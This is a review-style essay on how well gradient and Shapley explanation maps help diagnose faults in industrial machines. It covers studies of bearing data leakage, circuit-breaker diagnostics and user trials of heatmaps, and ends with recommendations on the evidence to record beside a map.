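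No published map seems to have revealed that the training and test sets shared bearings before someone changed the test set. The closest case is a 2021 study by Liefstingh and colleagues, who concluded from Grad-CAM maps that their networks had learned how the test stand responds to vibration. The maps succeeded there in showing what the networks used, but not how the researchers had divided the data.

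After one network's score had fallen, Vieira and colleagues plotted, for every bearing, the values of the 15 internal features with the largest weights for each fault. Recordings of the same bearing at four loads produced nearly identical patterns, while different bearings with the same inner-ring or outer-ring fault produced inconsistent ones. This is good evidence of memorisation, but it came from comparing bearings, which a map of a single window doesn't allow.

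A developer can measure whether a method would catch a shortcut by planting one. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes adding coughs at random moments to the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech. The network's score for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had almost certainly learned to use the coughs. A cough is easy to locate on a time map because it happens at one moment. For vibration data, a faint constant tone added to every recording of one fault would be a fairer test.

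Someone also has to notice what the map shows. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports an image experiment in which every bird in the training pictures had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. Attribution maps could reflect the background, but people who used them to judge the model gave it widely varying ratings. The paper concludes that people may not make reliable decisions even when a method can reveal such a shortcut.

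Maps could be more useful when no unseen bearing is available. Decker and colleagues compared only three networks, but those whose envelope maps agreed best with the fault frequency also found the most real faults. The paper does not mention splitting the six healthy bearings between training and testing, so some of the same leakage may affect its precision figures.

### Choosing a longer window

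In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) used explanations to change a model and measured the result. A logger recorded the electrical current of a small computing board while it ran an image-recognition program. A convolutional network classified the board as running normally, without its fan, or on too little voltage.

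They split each window into five components: the level of the current, its peaks, its slow changes, its fast changes, and the scale of those changes. They then computed a Shapley value for each component instead of using gradients. To leave out a component, they replaced it with one from real training recordings, which kept the altered signals fairly realistic.

The level mattered most, and its influence dropped where the network made mistakes. Jutte and Odyurt plotted the levels for each class and found that the normal and fanless conditions overlapped in a narrow range, where many of the errors occurred. They reasoned that a longer window would be less ambiguous because it would more often include several levels. Accuracy rose from 83.8% with windows of 100 readings to 87.9% with 200 and 92.3% with 400.

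The explanation led to a sensible hypothesis, and the experiment supported it. But longer windows often help, and a developer could have found the same improvement without the explanation by training on the same three lengths. Jutte and Odyurt argue that knowing the reason makes the choice more reliable on new data, but they didn't test this. They also report that the level's influence grew and became steadier with longer windows. A more accurate network would probably show this anyway, because Shapley values must add up to the difference between the network's output and a reference output.

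All the recordings came from one type of board, and the test data covered six runs of the program. The two confused classes differed in current by about one or two percent, so the network might misclassify another board's normal current. The explanation showed that the network relied on the absolute level, which could have prompted a test on a second board. Such a test seems a better use of the result than only lengthening the window.

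### From a map to a suspect component

High-voltage circuit breakers interrupt the current in a power grid. They rarely operate, so utilities have few labelled examples of their faults. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, built a system that needs only healthy recordings for its first stage:

1. Three vibration sensors and a microphone record the breaker opening, and software converts the signals to spectrograms.
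2. A network learns to compress and rebuild healthy spectrograms. If it rebuilds a new one badly, the system reports a fault.
3. A clustering method groups the compressed recordings without knowing the faults.
4. A small classifier learns to reproduce the groups, and Integrated Gradients explains its choice, with the average healthy spectrogram as the baseline.

They tested the system on a breaker whose spring they had tightened or loosened by 10% and whose damper oil they had thinned. The second stage detected 98.2% of the faulty operations, and the clusters matched the true conditions for 326 of 340 recordings.

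The raw maps were hard to read even for experts, so Hsu and colleagues reduced each one to a "diagnostics matrix" of four frequency bands by five 100-millisecond intervals. The matrices for a loosened spring with and without thinned oil were similar, so an engineer could guess that the two conditions were related. For thinned oil alone, the matrix highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, where the recording contained an extra burst of vibration.

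Each cell of the matrix keeps the highest of 640 scores, so one stray value can give the whole cell a high score. To check the underlying maps, Hsu and colleagues deleted up to 30% of each spectrogram, in order of importance or at random. Deleting the highest-scored parts changed the classifier's confidence much more than deleting random parts. The random control makes this better evidence than most deletion tests on machine data, although they replaced the deleted parts with zeros rather than healthy values.

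This supports the maps as explanations of the clusters, but the clusters may not depend only on the faults. In one analysis, the healthy recordings split into two subgroups that came from two different days. Hsu and colleagues found considerably larger differences between healthy and faulty recordings, but each fault condition also came from its own blocks of 30 operations. Some of the differences between clusters may therefore come from the conditions on the day.

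It is also untested whether someone can identify the faulty part from the matrix. Hsu and colleagues already knew which part they had altered when they interpreted the matrices, and they tested only one breaker, in a laboratory, with no current flowing through it. They also subtracted the healthy spectrogram from each faulty one, and the differences showed much of the same pattern as the matrices. An experiment in which technicians diagnosed the breaker using the subtraction, the matrix or neither would show whether the matrix adds anything.

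### What happened when people used explanations

No experiment seems to have timed or scored maintenance technicians diagnosing machines from sensor recordings with and without a gradient-based map. In the closest study, *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* (Meas, Machlev and colleagues, 2022), seven heating and ventilation engineers saw SHAP explanations of two faults in a shopping mall's air-handling unit, in three layouts. They preferred the layout that plotted the actual readings leading up to the fault, limited to the relevant variables. Two also wanted to know what the fault would cost if nobody fixed it, and one wanted a fault-free example for comparison.

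This written survey measured what the engineers liked, not whether they diagnosed faults better. The model had an F1 score of 0.997, but Meas and colleagues had randomly split readings taken every 15 minutes into training and test sets, so neighbouring readings from one fault could fall in both. The bearing studies had the same flaw.

The strongest evidence from a factory concerns pictures. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 Siemens workers to inspect 200 images of electronic products each. All of them saw an AI quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. They ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists and chest X-rays:

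| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Neither group became significantly faster or slower. The heatmaps improved accuracy in both jobs, but only the factory workers also became better at overruling the AI. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing, whereas a shadow on an X-ray is harder to verify. This fits the view in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that explanations help mainly when they let people check the answer.

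By that standard, a vibration map is closer to the X-ray, or worse, because the technician can't see a bearing fault by looking at a highlighted instant. A highlighted jump in pressure is closer to the missing component. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found that user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. The results may differ partly because some explanations were easier to verify than others.

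### A plausible map on a wrong alarm

Technicians who read recorded signals already use maps as confirmation. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, technicians labelled sleep stages with help from an AI. When the AI agreed with them and highlighted the regions they considered important, they moved on with confidence. This is efficient if the AI is right, but if both have made the same mistake, the map gives the technician less reason to look again.

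Bad maps don't reliably make people cautious either. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages with a model's help, and obviously faulty saliency maps did not significantly lower their trust, even when the model was inaccurate. The results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that maps helped people predict an image classifier's answers, but participants who saw the maps expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%.

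A plausible map should raise a technician's confidence only if wrong alarms tend to have implausible maps. Suppose 80 of 100 alarms are correct and experts find the maps plausible for 90% of the correct ones. If they also find the maps plausible for 30% of the 20 wrong alarms, 72 correct alarms and 6 wrong ones have plausible maps, so an alarm with a plausible map is correct 92% of the time. If they find the maps plausible for 90% of the wrong alarms too, the figure is still 80%, and any confidence the technician gains from the map is unjustified.

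Some methods probably come close to the second case. Gradient maps from an LSTM, for example, tend to brighten towards the end of the window for any alarm. A plant can measure the two percentages by showing engineers maps from old alarms without telling them which alarms were false.

### What to file beside a map

The record should start with the model's prediction error on machines it never saw in training, listed separately for each fault. On Case Western, the same network scored 100% when the test bearings had also appeared in training and 63% when they hadn't, and a map can't show which figure applies. If a plant has no record of individual bearings, Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors for testing. Nearby sensors pick up some of the same vibration, so holding out groups of them or entire machines is safer. For remaining life, the record should include the error in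 cycles and whether the model tends to predict too much life or too little.

The report should also show the map's deletion curve for the window next to curves for random deletions. The random deletions should remove the same number of readings in blocks of the same size, because scattered gaps damage a vibration signal differently from one long gap. The report should state which values replace the deleted readings, preferably values from healthy recordings under the same conditions. With 20 deletion levels and ten random orders, the curves take 220 runs of the network, few enough to do for every alarm. If the map's curve lies among the random ones, the technician should ignore the map.

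The developer needs to check agreement between retrained models only once per model version, by training several copies from different random starts and comparing their maps for the same windows. In the engine study by Nguyen and colleagues, agreement between two copies was only about 0.6. When agreement is that low, the report should list only the sensors that most copies highlight.

Pashami and colleagues argue that a maintenance system's value depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. After each repair, the technician should record the fault they found. A few hundred such records would let a plant compare how often technicians found the fault where the map pointed, with and without seeing the map.
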